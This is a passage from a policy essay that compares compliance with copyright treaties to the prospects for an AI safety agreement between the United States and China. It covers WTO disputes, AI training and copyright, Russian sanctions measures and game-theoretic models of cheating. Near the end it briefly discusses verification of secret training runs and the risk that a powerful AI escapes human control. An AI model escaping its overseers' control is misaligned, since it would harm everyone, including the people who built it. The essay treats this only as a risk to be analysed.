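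The American complaint has also widened. The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026) quotes a senior American trade official who accused Beijing of targeting entire industries for global dominance. China could comply with every clause on trade secrets without resolving that complaint.

### China's rules on foreign lawsuits

In March 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued rules on intellectual property disputes with foreigners. The rules let agencies take countermeasures against foreigners who use such disputes "as an excuse to contain and suppress China" or who discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations. They also bar anyone from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign enforcement action that China considers discriminatory, and violators may owe damages to the Chinese party. In December 2025 China amended its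 Foreign Trade Law, and the USTR says the change appears to let the State Council intervene in intellectual property cases.

The practical risk falls on companies that do business in both countries. An American company that wins a patent suit in Texas against a Chinese competitor might need its Chinese subsidiary, bank or distributor to help it collect. Under the rules, that help could be unlawful in China.

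The USTR called China's rules troubling in April 2026 but gave no example of their use, though it had good reason to mention one. This is reasonable evidence that China had not yet used them openly. It is weaker evidence about their effect, because the rules, like China's earlier orders against foreign patent suits (DS611), can deter companies from suing without any public action.

China has since proposed similar powers for trade secrets. A draft published by its commerce ministry in October 2026 would let the government restrict trade, investment and entry into the country for foreigners whose theft of Chinese secrets threatens national security or "development interests". *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets* (Yin, 2026) cites Chinese experts who see the draft as protection for Chinese businesses, which is plausible because Chinese companies now own technology worth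 stealing. But "development interests" could cover almost anything, and the government would both make the accusation and impose the penalty, much as the United States does under Section 301.

### What the two powers still agreed on

Both governments stayed in Berne, the UCC and TRIPS during these years and took on new duties. The United States joined the Marrakesh Treaty in 2019 and China joined in 2022. The treaty requires copyright exceptions for books in formats that blind people can read. China also joined the Hague system for registering industrial designs in 2022, seven years after the United States.

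WIPO's members adopted two more treaties in 2024, both by consensus. The first, adopted in May, deals with genetic resources, such as medicinal plants, and the traditional knowledge of the people who use them. A company that seeks a patent on an invention based on such a plant must disclose where the plant came from. States may penalise a company that does not, but generally may not cancel its patent unless it acted fraudulently. The second, adopted in Riyadh in November, simplifies the paperwork for protecting designs.

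Negotiators adopted both texts by consensus, but each treaty takes effect only after 15 ratifications or accessions and binds only the states that have joined. The genetic resources treaty would require more change from the United States than from China. Chinese patent law has required applicants to disclose the source of genetic material since 2009, while American law has no general disclosure rule. In its 2026 report, the USTR criticises Indonesia over a similar requirement and India over the approval that foreigners need before they patent inventions based on Indian biological resources. The Riyadh treaty would require much less change, and design owners in both countries would benefit from simpler forms.

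### The argument that paying for data would lose the race

Companies train AI systems on enormous collections of text, images and music, and copying a work into such a collection normally requires its owner's permission. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the United States could not win the AI race if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American developers could not rely on fair use, the flexible exception in American copyright law. President Trump said that July that an AI company could not be expected to pay for every book and article its system had learned from, and that China was not doing so.

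The repeated-game model has fixed payoffs, so it is poorly suited to a case where a few years of free data could give one country a permanent lead in a decisive technology. That country's government might accept any later retaliation over copyright.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property when they train models, and its copyright law has no general exception for training. But the US Trade Representative still describes widespread online piracy in China, and a Chinese developer probably runs less risk of a ruinous lawsuit than an American one.

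It is harder to show that having to pay for copyrighted works would decide the AI race. In 2025 Anthropic, another American AI company, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles. That is a lot of money for authors, but the leading developers were already spending far more on computers. Smaller companies might struggle much more with such costs, and getting permission to use millions of obscure works could take longer than paying for them.

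### The three-step test

Under Berne, states may make an exception to an author's right to control copying only if it meets three conditions, known as the three-step test. The exception must apply only in "certain special cases", must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Members agreed on the test at Stockholm in 1967 and kept it in the 1971 text. TRIPS extends almost the same test to all the economic rights in copyright.

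The WTO panel that heard the dispute over music in American bars (DS160) gave the fullest reading of the test. A special case has to be clearly defined and narrow. An exception conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners usually earn money from a work, including important ways they are likely to develop. Prejudice becomes unreasonable when owners lose, or could lose, an unreasonable amount of income. Payment can help meet this last condition. The delegates at Stockholm thought heavy photocopying by companies might be acceptable if authors were paid fairly.

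Suppose a developer in California copies a London novelist's book to train a chatbot. American novelists get the same treatment, so the London novelist has to rely on Berne's minimum standards.

Supporters of free training argue that a developer copies a novelist's book to find patterns in language, and that this does not replace the book for any reader. Opponents reply that an exception for every published work can hardly be a "special case" under the three-step test. They also point out that publishers now sell training licences, which makes licensing a normal way to earn money from a book. The licensing argument is partly circular, since few developers would buy a licence if the law did not require one. A better argument for the novelist is that a chatbot can produce cheap novels in her genre and take her readers. The test does not clearly settle whether competition from books that copy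 none of her sentences counts as a loss.

### National exceptions and court rulings

States have dealt with training in very different ways.

| Place | Rule | What the copyright owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A 2018 amendment allows copying for data analysis and other uses where nobody enjoys the work itself | The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner |
| Singapore | A 2021 law allows copying for computer analysis, including commercial use | The developer must have lawful access, but a contract cannot exclude the exception |
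| European Union | A 2019 directive allows copying for data mining | Owners can opt out, except against research and cultural institutions mining for scientific research |
| United States | No specific exception; courts apply fair use | Depends on the case |
| China | No specific exception; the 2023 rules require respect for intellectual property | Depends on enforcement |
| India | A government working paper of December 2025 proposes a compulsory licence | Payment, but no right to refuse |

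The EU's opt-out may conflict with the Berne Convention's ban on formalities, because requiring authors to post a machine-readable notice to stop data mining seems to be a formality. The usual defence is that the notice only limits an exception to copyright, and the copyright itself exists without it. This argument is reasonable, but an author who has never heard of the notice still loses control over whether AI is trained on their work.

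American judges have disagreed about whether copying protected works to build AI is fair use. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected fair use for a company that had copied legal summaries to build a competing search tool, which did not generate text. In June two judges in San Francisco sided with AI developers on training. One found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, which led to the Anthropic settlement. The other ruled for Meta only because the authors had offered too little evidence that its system would harm the market for their books. He expected that training without permission would often be illegal, and he dismissed the warning that such rulings would stop the technology because he thought companies expecting to earn billions would find a way to pay.

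European courts have also ruled both for and against AI developers. In November 2025 a London court held that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics, that this counted as copying them, and that the data-mining exception did not apply. Both were trial court decisions that depended on their own facts and national law.

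### How far states have stretched the rules

In its 2026 Special 301 report, the USTR is cautious about other countries' copyright exceptions for AI. It supports voluntary licensing and legal frameworks "that ensure copyrights are respected", a position in tension with the president's remarks of July 2025. It notes deep concern among both copyright owners and AI developers about India's proposed compulsory licence, and plans to follow the proposal closely. It is also monitoring how the EU's AI Act affects copyright and trade secrets. Japan and Singapore have the broadest exceptions, but neither is among the 26 trading partners listed. Listing them for those exceptions would be awkward because American courts might allow the same uses.

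That position could become expensive for the United States, which exports more copyrighted work than any other country. If American courts settle on a broad exception, any other government can adopt the same one for American films and books.

None of the main players has left Berne or announced that it is setting aside its rules to win the AI race. Japan and Singapore passed their data-mining exceptions before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the current race cannot explain them. Australia's government ruled out such an exception in October 2025, despite requests from technology companies. The clearest breaches in these years were outside copyright, in China's orders against foreign patent suits and in the American tariffs. On AI training, competition has so far led to pressure to read vague rules broadly.

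The United States and China are also arguing about training one AI model on another's output, which copyright treaties barely cover. Xu reports that in July 2026 Beijing rejected allegations that Chinese companies had trained their models on American AI systems. The Berne Convention protects authors, and American law generally denies copyright to text generated without human authorship. An American developer whose chatbot's answers were used to train a Chinese model would probably have to rely on its terms of service or on trade secret law.

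A government that thought the American approach to AI training broke the three-step test could take the United States to the WTO, but it would gain little. The United States could block an adverse ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Even if the case reached penalties, arbitrators who followed DS160 would count only the income that foreign authors had already been earning, which would be small because the market for training licences is new.

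Since March 2026, governments have also been able to bring TRIPS complaints about measures that break no rule but deprive their country of benefits it had reasonably expected. WTO members had long agreed not to bring such complaints, but that moratorium expired at their ministerial conference that month, according to the USTR's report. A government could argue that an AI exception costs its authors income they were entitled to expect, even if the exception passes the three-step test. If it won, the other side would have to offer some adjustment but not withdraw the exception.

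## Rights set aside in open conflict: Saudi Arabia from 2017, Russia from 2022

The United States and China went on trading and negotiating while they argued over patents. Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in 2017, and Russia has been under heavy Western sanctions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. TRIPS binds all these countries and has a clause for such crises. The Berne Convention has no such clause, so a state that relies on the one in TRIPS still has copyright duties under Berne, though nobody can penalise it there for breaking them.

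### The security exception

The clause is Article 73, which the ILA American Branch's *Article 73 Security Exceptions* (2023) reproduces. It lets a state withhold information to protect its security, and lets it carry out its duties under the UN Charter. It also lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

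Governments disagree about who decides whether a state has met these conditions. The United States and Bahrain have argued that the state itself decides, which would let any government set TRIPS aside by declaring an emergency. A WTO panel rejected this reading in 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. That panel was interpreting identical words in the WTO's agreement on trade in goods. The WTO panel in the case between Qatar and Saudi Arabia (DS567) used the same method, which consists of four questions.

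1. Is there a war or an emergency in international relations? The panel decides this for itself. Armed conflict or a serious crisis counts, but a political or economic quarrel does not unless it raises defence or public-order concerns.
2. Did the state act during the emergency?
3. Has the state explained its essential security interests clearly enough for the panel to look for a link between them and the action?
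4. Could the state plausibly have thought that the action would protect those interests?

A state mostly defines its own security interests, and the plausibility test is easy to pass. The main limit is that a government must act in good faith, so it may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest to escape its obligations.

### Saudi Arabia and beoutQ

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia broke off diplomatic and trade relations with Qatar, closed the border and ordered Qataris to leave. It accused Qatar of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. beIN, a Qatari-owned broadcaster, held the regional rights to Premier League football and other international sport. That August a pirate service called beoutQ began showing beIN's programmes in Saudi Arabia. By October it was putting its own logo over beIN's channels and broadcasting them by satellite to people who bought a decoder box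 and a subscription in Saudi shops. The boxes later turned up in Morocco, Oman and Bahrain.

beIN wrote to the Saudi media ministry three times in five months. The media regulator replied to the first letter that nobody had proved that regular shops were selling unlicensed devices. European football's governing body, UEFA, and BBC Studios complained in 2018. beIN could not sue either, because Saudi measures against showing sympathy for Qatar kept Saudi lawyers from representing it.

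Qatar took the case to the WTO. In June 2020 a panel found that Saudi Arabia had broken TRIPS by keeping beIN from hiring a lawyer, and by not prosecuting beoutQ despite evidence that people under Saudi jurisdiction were running it.

The panel then held under Article 73 that there had been an emergency since 5 June 2017, without taking a position on the accusations against Qatar. It also accepted protection from terrorism and extremism as an essential security interest. It found that the article's exception covered the measures that kept lawyers away from beIN, because a government that had barred Qataris from the country might plausibly want to keep them out of its courts too.

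The security exception did not cover Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ. Saudi police could have acted against beoutQ without any Saudi having to deal with a Qatari, and the piracy also hurt copyright owners in countries outside the dispute. Brazil, which joined the case as a third party, said it failed to see how letting a copyright pirate operate could protect any country's security.

So in a crisis a state may shut an enemy's companies out of its civil courts, but it must still prosecute large-scale pirates. This gives a foreign copyright owner some protection, though that protection depends on prosecutors whose government has just broken off relations with the owner's country.

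Saudi Arabia had also come close to suspending copyright formally. In a circular of 19 June 2017, it threatened that companies distributing media without a licence would lose the right to protect their intellectual property. The panel made no finding against the circular, because Qatar had not shown that any Saudi authority had applied it to beIN.

Saudi Gazette reported that the panel had "fully accepted" the national security defence, but the panel had accepted it for only one of the two breaches. According to headlines collected in World IP Review's *Saudi Arabia defends IP system despite TRIPS breach*, the Saudi intellectual property office cracked down on infringing websites within a week of the ruling. But in July the government revoked beIN's permission to broadcast, which left Saudi viewers with no legal way to watch several competitions. The ruling may not have been the only reason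 for the crackdown, since a Saudi-backed takeover of Newcastle United, a Premier League club, was pending, and beoutQ had pirated the league's matches.

Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020, when the Appellate Body had too few members to hear the case. Qatar's Government Communications Office invited it to agree to arbitration instead and pointed out that international law permits countermeasures against a state that blocks the settlement of a dispute. The two governments then reconciled, and in April 2022 Qatar told the WTO that it would end the case and not seek adoption of the panel's report, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). The ruling therefore never bound Saudi Arabia. Both the collapse of beIN's legal position and the end of the dispute followed changes in diplomatic relations between the two governments.

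### What Russia decreed

Russia's first measure concerned patents. Article 1360 of its civil code lets the government allow someone to use an invention without the owner's consent in an emergency affecting defence, security, life or health. The user must pay the owner, and in October 2021 the government set the payment at 0.5 percent of the user's revenue from the invention. On 6 March 2022, ten days after the invasion began, Decree 299 cut this payment to zero for owners connected with "unfriendly" states. Baker McKenzie's *Russia Adopts Zero Compensation to Patent Owners from Unfriendly Countries* puts the number of these states at 48.

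The change cost patent owners little money. On sales of 1 billion roubles, an owner would have received 5 million roubles under the old rule and nothing under the new one. Losing control of the invention costs an owner far more, but the government could already impose that. It had reportedly done so only twice by April 2022, both times for medicines during the pandemic, according to Morgan Lewis' *Russian Decree Undermines Value of Certain Patents* (2022).

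The Russian patent office argued that the decree was compatible with the country's treaties. FIPS's *Background Paper on the Zero Remuneration Rate* (2022) stressed that nobody could use a patent freely without a government decision, and cited Article 30 of TRIPS. But use without the owner's consent falls under Article 31, which requires "adequate remuneration". A zero rate is hard to call adequate, and setting the rate by nationality conflicts with national treatment.

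That leaves Article 73. No WTO panel has ruled on the decree, but Russia could easily show that there was an emergency. One objection is that Russia caused the emergency by invading Ukraine and so cannot invoke it in good faith. But the 2019 panel thought it irrelevant who was responsible for the crisis.

The plausibility test is a bigger obstacle. Making a patented drug during a shortage protects people's health, but refusing to pay the owner adds no protection. Russia could reply that the money might help states that were arming Ukraine, which is similar to the American reason for seizing French royalties in the Second World War. Western governments were probably reluctant to bring the case, since they rely on security exceptions for their own trade sanctions and a strict ruling could be used against them.

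The second measure allowed parallel imports, which are genuine goods, such as phones, that a dealer buys abroad and brings into the country without the trademark owner's consent. Ercoli (2022) describes a provision of March 2022 that let the government exclude groups of products from intellectual property protection, and the government used it for brands whose owners had stopped supplying Russia. Allowing parallel imports is harder to call a breach, because TRIPS leaves each member free to decide on them as long as it does not discriminate by nationality. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Online Sellers Seek New Workarounds as Moscow Tightens Import Controls* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government was tightening product certification to curb grey (unofficial) imports and raise revenue, aims that have little to do with trademark owners.

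The third measure probably matters most for copyright. Under presidential Decree 322, a Russian who owes an owner from an unfriendly state money for intellectual property must pay it into a special rouble account in Russia, and the owner cannot freely withdraw it. The Russian Supreme Court's presidium approved guidance on the decree in June 2026. According to the court's announcement, *Президиум ВС России под председательством Игоря Краснова утвердил правовые позиции*, the decree applies however the debt arose, so it covers damages for piracy as well as licence fees. Owners who have kept their contracts with Russians and continue to do business in Russia are exempt.

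*Контрсанкции и недружественная юрисдикция* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, describes a case in which a foreign company sued a Russian trader for copying a work of art. The two agreed that the trader would pay the company's Russian representative, but the courts refused to approve the settlement because it evaded the decree.

Soviet publishers also paid some foreign authors in roubles that had to stay in the country, but the Soviet Union then had no treaty obligation to pay those authors anything. Russia now recognises the debt but withholds the money. The exemption also gives individual companies a reason to stay in Russia. A film studio that left in protest at the war loses access to its royalties, while a competitor that stayed is paid as usual.

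### What Russia only considered

According to JD Supra, Russia's economy ministry was reportedly considering in March 2022 whether to allow unauthorised use of some foreign-owned works, such as software, but the government had not changed its protection of copyrights or trademarks. Other press reports that month went further, saying Russia was about to legalise software piracy. Proposals to license foreign films without the owners' consent were also reportedly under consideration but had not been adopted.

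A ministry's proposal can still affect behaviour, because a company may copy software more readily if it expects the government to forgive the copying. But foreign copyright survived. The Supreme Court assumed in its June 2026 guidance that foreign owners can still sue Russian copiers and win damages, since otherwise there would be nothing to pay into the special accounts.

### Peppa Pig in court

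The best-known case began before the war, in September 2021, when the British company Entertainment One sued a Russian trader, Ivan Kozhevnikov, for using images of the cartoon characters Peppa Pig and Daddy Pig. It asked for 40,000 roubles, then about €500. On 3 March 2022 a commercial court in Kirov dismissed the claim, reasoning that a British company's lawsuit was an abuse of law because Britain had imposed sanctions on Russia. Richter (2022) points out in *Copyright claims dismissed because of "Western sanctions"* that the court relied on a presidential decree that dealt with currency and securities and did not mention copyright.

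An appeal court reversed the judgment in June 2022. According to Zuykov's *The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in the Peppa Pig case* (2022), the court relied on the Russian constitution's protection of property and on Russia's membership of Berne, the UCC and the Madrid system for international trademark registration. Patentica, a law firm, says the same owner had won around 300 Russian cases in earlier years.

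The reversal did not settle the matter. Richter reports that courts had dismissed 18 similar suits and upheld three, though the wording is ambiguous and the figures may refer to something else. Some courts were certainly still rejecting claims years later because of the owner's home state. In a trademark case that reached the Supreme Court in 2026, an appeal court had cancelled an award because the owner was registered in an unfriendly state, and a higher court had upheld that decision. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that judges must check whether the owner itself had acted against Russia, according to РАПСИ's *ВС разъяснил нюансы взыскания компенсации за нарушение прав на товарные знаки* (2026).

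The claimant in that case had bought the right to sue from a Russian firm that held an exclusive licence for the trademark. Russian businesses therefore also lose money when courts ignore foreign rights, so the system has some defenders inside the country.

Patent owners who left Russia also risk being forced to license their inventions. In October 2026 the Supreme Court ordered Nissan Chemical of Japan and Intervet International of the Netherlands to license theirs to a Russian company that wanted to make its own version of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for pets. The court relied on an ordinary rule about patents left unused for years, not the zero-payment decree, and noted that supplies had stopped between 2023 and 2025 (РАПСИ's *ВС не допустил нехватку на рынке жизненно важного препарата для животных* (2026)). Many countries allow such licences, but in this case a boycott helped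 to create the shortage that justified one.

The specialist Intellectual Property Court had earlier sent the Bravecto case back for fuller evidence that the drug was unavailable. This may help explain why foreign drug makers asked the prime minister in 2026 to move all compulsory-licence cases to that court (Колесникова, *Иностранные фармкомпании попросили Мишустина разобраться с патентными войнами*).

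### Trademark filings

The head of the Russian patent office, Yuri Zubov, said in June 2026 that foreign companies had cut their trademark registrations very substantially and were mostly renewing old ones (ПРАЙМ's *Иностранные компании существенно сократили объемы регистрации своих брендов* (2026)). But China now registers more trademarks in Russia than any other foreign country, and Ведомости's *Бизнес из стран АТР в 2,3 раза увеличил регистрации товарных знаков* (2026) reports that registrations by Asia-Pacific companies had risen 2.3-fold.

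Trademark renewals are modest evidence that companies expect Russian courts to protect their trademarks, because they would otherwise have little reason to pay for them. But renewal is also a cheap way to guard against someone else registering the name. Reliable figures on wartime piracy and licensing income are scarce, partly because many of the companies that would have collected them have left Russia.

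### Treaties and retaliation

Russia has not withdrawn from Berne. The Dutch treaty register, which lists accessions as late as November 2025, records no renunciation of the 1971 text. There is also no sign that Russia has left the WTO, which it would have to do to end its obligations under TRIPS.

The US Patent and Trademark Office cut its ties with the Russian patent office in 2022, which ended cooperation between officials but left Russian owners' rights intact. The EU went further in June 2024, when its fourteenth package of sanctions told patent and trademark offices in member states to stop accepting new applications from Russian nationals and companies, with some exceptions. The EU justified the ban as a response to Russia's treatment of European owners. The ban did not affect existing rights or copyright, which needs no application.

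Even Ukraine did not manage to shut out Russian rights completely. In the opinion article *Брудна торгівля. Як українці фінансують війну Путіна проти себе*, Іванюк (2026) complained that Russian-owned intellectual property was disguised and still earning money there. Meanwhile, Russia still wants protection abroad. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin called for measures to protect Russian owners in other countries and counter unlawful use of their copyrights (РАПСИ's *Мишустин заявил о необходимости защиты интеллектуальных прав россиян за рубежом* (2026)).

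### Did the rules survive?

The case that the treaties still restrained Russia is stronger than one might expect. After 2022 the threat of losing Western trade gave Russia little reason to comply, because sanctions had already cut so much of that trade. In the repeated-game model, a state already receiving P, the payoff after cooperation breaks down, has little more to lose by cheating. Russia could have suspended all Western copyrights, yet it stayed in the treaties, and its higher courts told lower ones not to reject claims on nationality alone. It may have wanted to protect its own exporters and the Russian firms that hold foreign licences, and it may have hoped that some companies would return.

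The argument that the rules failed rests on what owners actually received. Saudi Arabia left beIN unable to enforce its rights. A Western studio that has left Russia can win in court there and still be unable to transfer the money out of the country. Discrimination by nationality is also spreading to other areas of Russian law. Euronews' *Недружественные страны* (2026) reports that people in Russia can now legalise cars stolen abroad, and that the "unfriendly" label can excuse them from returning a child taken from another country or paying foreign creditors.

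Both cases are weak tests of what happens when the stakes are high. They mostly concerned football, cartoon pigs and flea treatments, and neither government stood to gain a military advantage from them. Russia and the West set aside ordinary trade rules far more thoroughly than copyright in energy, weapons components and advanced electronics, where the stakes were higher. Copyright may have lasted better partly because governments had less to gain by breaking it.

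## How far copyright is a fair guide to an AI safety agreement

Sceptics of an AI safety agreement often point to how states have kept earlier promises. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument about China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They write that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop its partners from enforcing its obligations. In their view, American companies more or less obey treaties because American courts enforce them, but the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. They therefore expect Beijing to sign an AI agreement in order to cheat. They add that China trails in AI models and the chips that run them, so slowing everyone else would help it catch up. As precedents,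 they cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties.

They also think it would be almost impossible to check whether China was complying. The same AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would find nothing changed. They would rather deny China advanced chips and chipmaking tools. (A note discloses that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument.)

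McBride and Thierer (2025) argue more broadly, in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened. Nuclear weapons require scarce, bulky materials that inspectors can track. Training an advanced AI system is also expensive, but the cost is falling fast, and checking one would probably require access to code and data that companies and governments guard closely. McBride and Thierer favour talks between governments but think it would be foolish for the United States, which leads in AI, to accept binding limits.

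### Chinese and American breaches

The copyright record supports part of this case. China passed the laws it had promised in 1992, but its factories kept exporting pirated discs for four more years. If China's main commitment in an AI agreement were to pass a new law, other governments would have good reason to doubt that it would be enforced.

But China did comply when other governments could see the breach and Chinese trade was at stake. It closed disc factories in 1996 and changed its copyright law after losing a WTO case, so "consistently" is too strong. Dodge and Hochberg cite only one concrete example, an article on the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment.

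They also overstate American compliance. Congress barred anyone from relying on the Berne Convention in an American court, and it has kept its music exemption for a quarter of a century since the United States lost the case at the WTO. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) lists American limits on sugar imports among breaches of the pre-WTO trade rules. It also reports that two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, although a naval treaty of the 1920s allowed 33,000. Japan broke the same treaty more seriously, and often in secret.

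The sceptics could fairly reply that the music exemption is a public statute, while their concern is secret breaches. An open breach of an AI agreement would at least give the other side a chance to respond.

Dodge and Hochberg think well-run export controls could preserve the Western advantage for close to ten years. This remedy assumes some of the visibility they deny, since export controls work only if officials can find out where advanced chips go. An agreement to limit computing power would also depend on tracking chips. But the United States can control its exports without China's consent, whereas inspectors would need that consent to enter a Chinese data centre.

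### Copying in public, training in private

Pirates have to sell copies to make money, so publishers can find the pirated copies in shops. A government doesn't need customers for a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, and could keep the finished model for its own laboratories or armed forces. In the repeated-game model, secrecy increases k, the number of years before the other side responds.

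The Soviet Union's conduct from 1973 shows how differently one government can treat obligations whose breach is easy to see and those whose breach can be hidden. That year it joined the UCC and, according to one press report, stopped selling pirated foreign journals. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that it also started Biopreparat that year, a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed more than 50,000 people. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspections. Western governments learned the programme's scale only from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

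A leading AI project might be harder to hide than an anthrax factory. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses data centres drawing about a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, as the benchmark for the most advanced training. But a data centre of that size can also have an ordinary commercial use, which an anthrax factory does not.

Copyright also has private owners, such as the company behind Peppa Pig, who do most of the policing. A secret training run has no obvious victim who would notice and sue. Insiders and political opponents are the nearest substitutes. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear programme in 2002, and international inspectors then confirmed the breach. But such people may come forward too late, as the first defector from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, left 16 years after it began.

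Copyright and AI safety agreements also affect companies' interests in opposite ways. Film studios and publishers wanted governments to enforce copyright and lobbied for sanctions against countries that did not. An AI agreement would restrain the companies with the most money and expertise in the field, and Finke expects such companies to try to get the limits relaxed. Abbott thought that TRIPS rules would outlast the WTO because their beneficiaries would defend them in national politics. Everyone would benefit from avoiding an AI disaster, but the public is not organised the way a film studio is. The best counterweight may be that a company under limits has a strong interest in its competitors being limited too.

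AI may be easier to police than copyright in one respect, because fewer organisations are involved. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, estimates that about two dozen organisations in the two countries do the most advanced work, most of them with close ties to the state. AI laboratories are therefore more like China's disc factories than its market stalls, which were too numerous to police. The essay warns that this advantage will not last, because companies are releasing powerful models that anyone can download and run.

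### A lead that cannot be undone

Governments have usually been able to remedy copyright breaches later, as the United States did when it restored older foreign copyrights in 1994. A novelist whose book was pirated in 1990 can still benefit from compensation paid in 1995.

A country that gained a large enough lead in AI by cheating might never have to settle, because its rival could retaliate only if the rival still had something the cheating country needed. The basic model leaves this out. In that model, retaliation always lowers the cheating country's payoff from T (the payoff from cheating while the other side complies) to P (the payoff after cooperation breaks down).

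Suppose instead that when the rival finally responds, there is a probability q that it is too late. The cheat then keeps T for ever. With probability 1−q the response works and the cheat gets P from then on. Complying is worth R a year. Cheating is worth T for the first k years, and after that an average of qT + (1−q)P. If δ is again the weight a government puts on next year compared with this one, cheating is worth as much as a steady yearly payment of

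T − (1−q)δ^k(T−P).

Complying is at least as good when R is no smaller than this, which rearranges to

(1−q)δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T=5, R=3 and P=1 as before, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9 and k is 1, the left-hand side is 0.9 when there is no chance of a lasting lead (q=0), and the agreement holds easily. At q=0.3 the left-hand side is 0.63, which is still enough. At q=0.5 it is 0.45, and the agreement fails.

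If a breach might give a lasting lead, governments also have less time to respond to it. With q at zero, these governments would comply even if each expected a breach to go unanswered for six years. At q=0.3 the limit is three years. If q is above 0.5, the agreement fails however patient the governments are and however quickly they respond, because the left-hand side can't exceed 1−q. This is the most precise version of the sceptics' argument, and we can't learn from the history of copyright what q would be for AI.

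*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the problem in more detail. A leading country and one that is six months behind both agree to stop improving their AI, and either may secretly resume. If the other side does not find out in time, the breach can't be reversed. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A chance of only about 32 percent of catching cheating in time is enough to deter it, because a cheater would then have a 32 percent chance of 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of 3.2, which averages about 2.5, the same as complying.

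Monitoring gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating later advances faster. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have to find a breach sooner, which costs more. By month 19, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worth signing.

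Gan describes the figures as illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Without that assumption, cheating is not decisive, because in the same model a leader that waits out a three-year pause while its rival cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first. Still, copyright has no equivalent of this shrinking window. A country that had followed the Berne Convention for fifty years was no closer to a decisive gain from piracy than one that had just joined.

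### When cheating endangers the cheat

Unlike a printer who pirates a novel, a state that secretly builds a very powerful AI system could be harmed by what it makes, because it might lose control of the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes three dangers for the United States in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people: the country could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or the AI could escape human control, which would ruin the winner as well.

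This danger lowers T. If T falls from 5 to 4, the right-hand side of the condition falls to one third, so 0.45 is now enough and the agreement that failed at q=0.5 holds. A more dangerous race would lower P too. If P falls to 0 while T stays at 5, the right-hand side is 0.4, and the agreement holds.

If the danger is so great that T is smaller than R, a side that cheats while the other complies ends up worse off, however long the cheating stays hidden. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) both describe the contest this way, as a trust dilemma. Each side would rather keep a mutual pause than break it, but will race if it expects the other to, so either a pause or a race can sustain itself.

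*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how much the decision to race depends on what each side believes about the other. In the example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. Counting only these disasters, racing is the smaller risk. An agreement would make holding back the smaller risk only if it convinced Washington that the chance of a secret Chinese project was below 10 percent.

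Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a pause serves each country's own interest, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments think a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race, both pause. If they care more about losing and are almost level, both race. In other cases, the country ahead pauses out of caution and the country behind races to overtake it, which is what Dodge and Hochberg fear from China. The outcome depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about what the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

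The shared danger also covers only some uses of AI. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) sees a common interest in preventing accidents, like the American and Soviet interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear launch. But he doubts that either country will give up AI that can break into an enemy's computers. An attack that goes as planned harms only the target, so T stays high. Rivals might therefore keep an agreement about losing control of AI and break one about AI weapons.

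### Governments choose the treaties they sign

A good record of compliance can mislead, because governments seldom sign what they expect to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not. She hears roughly the same small number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

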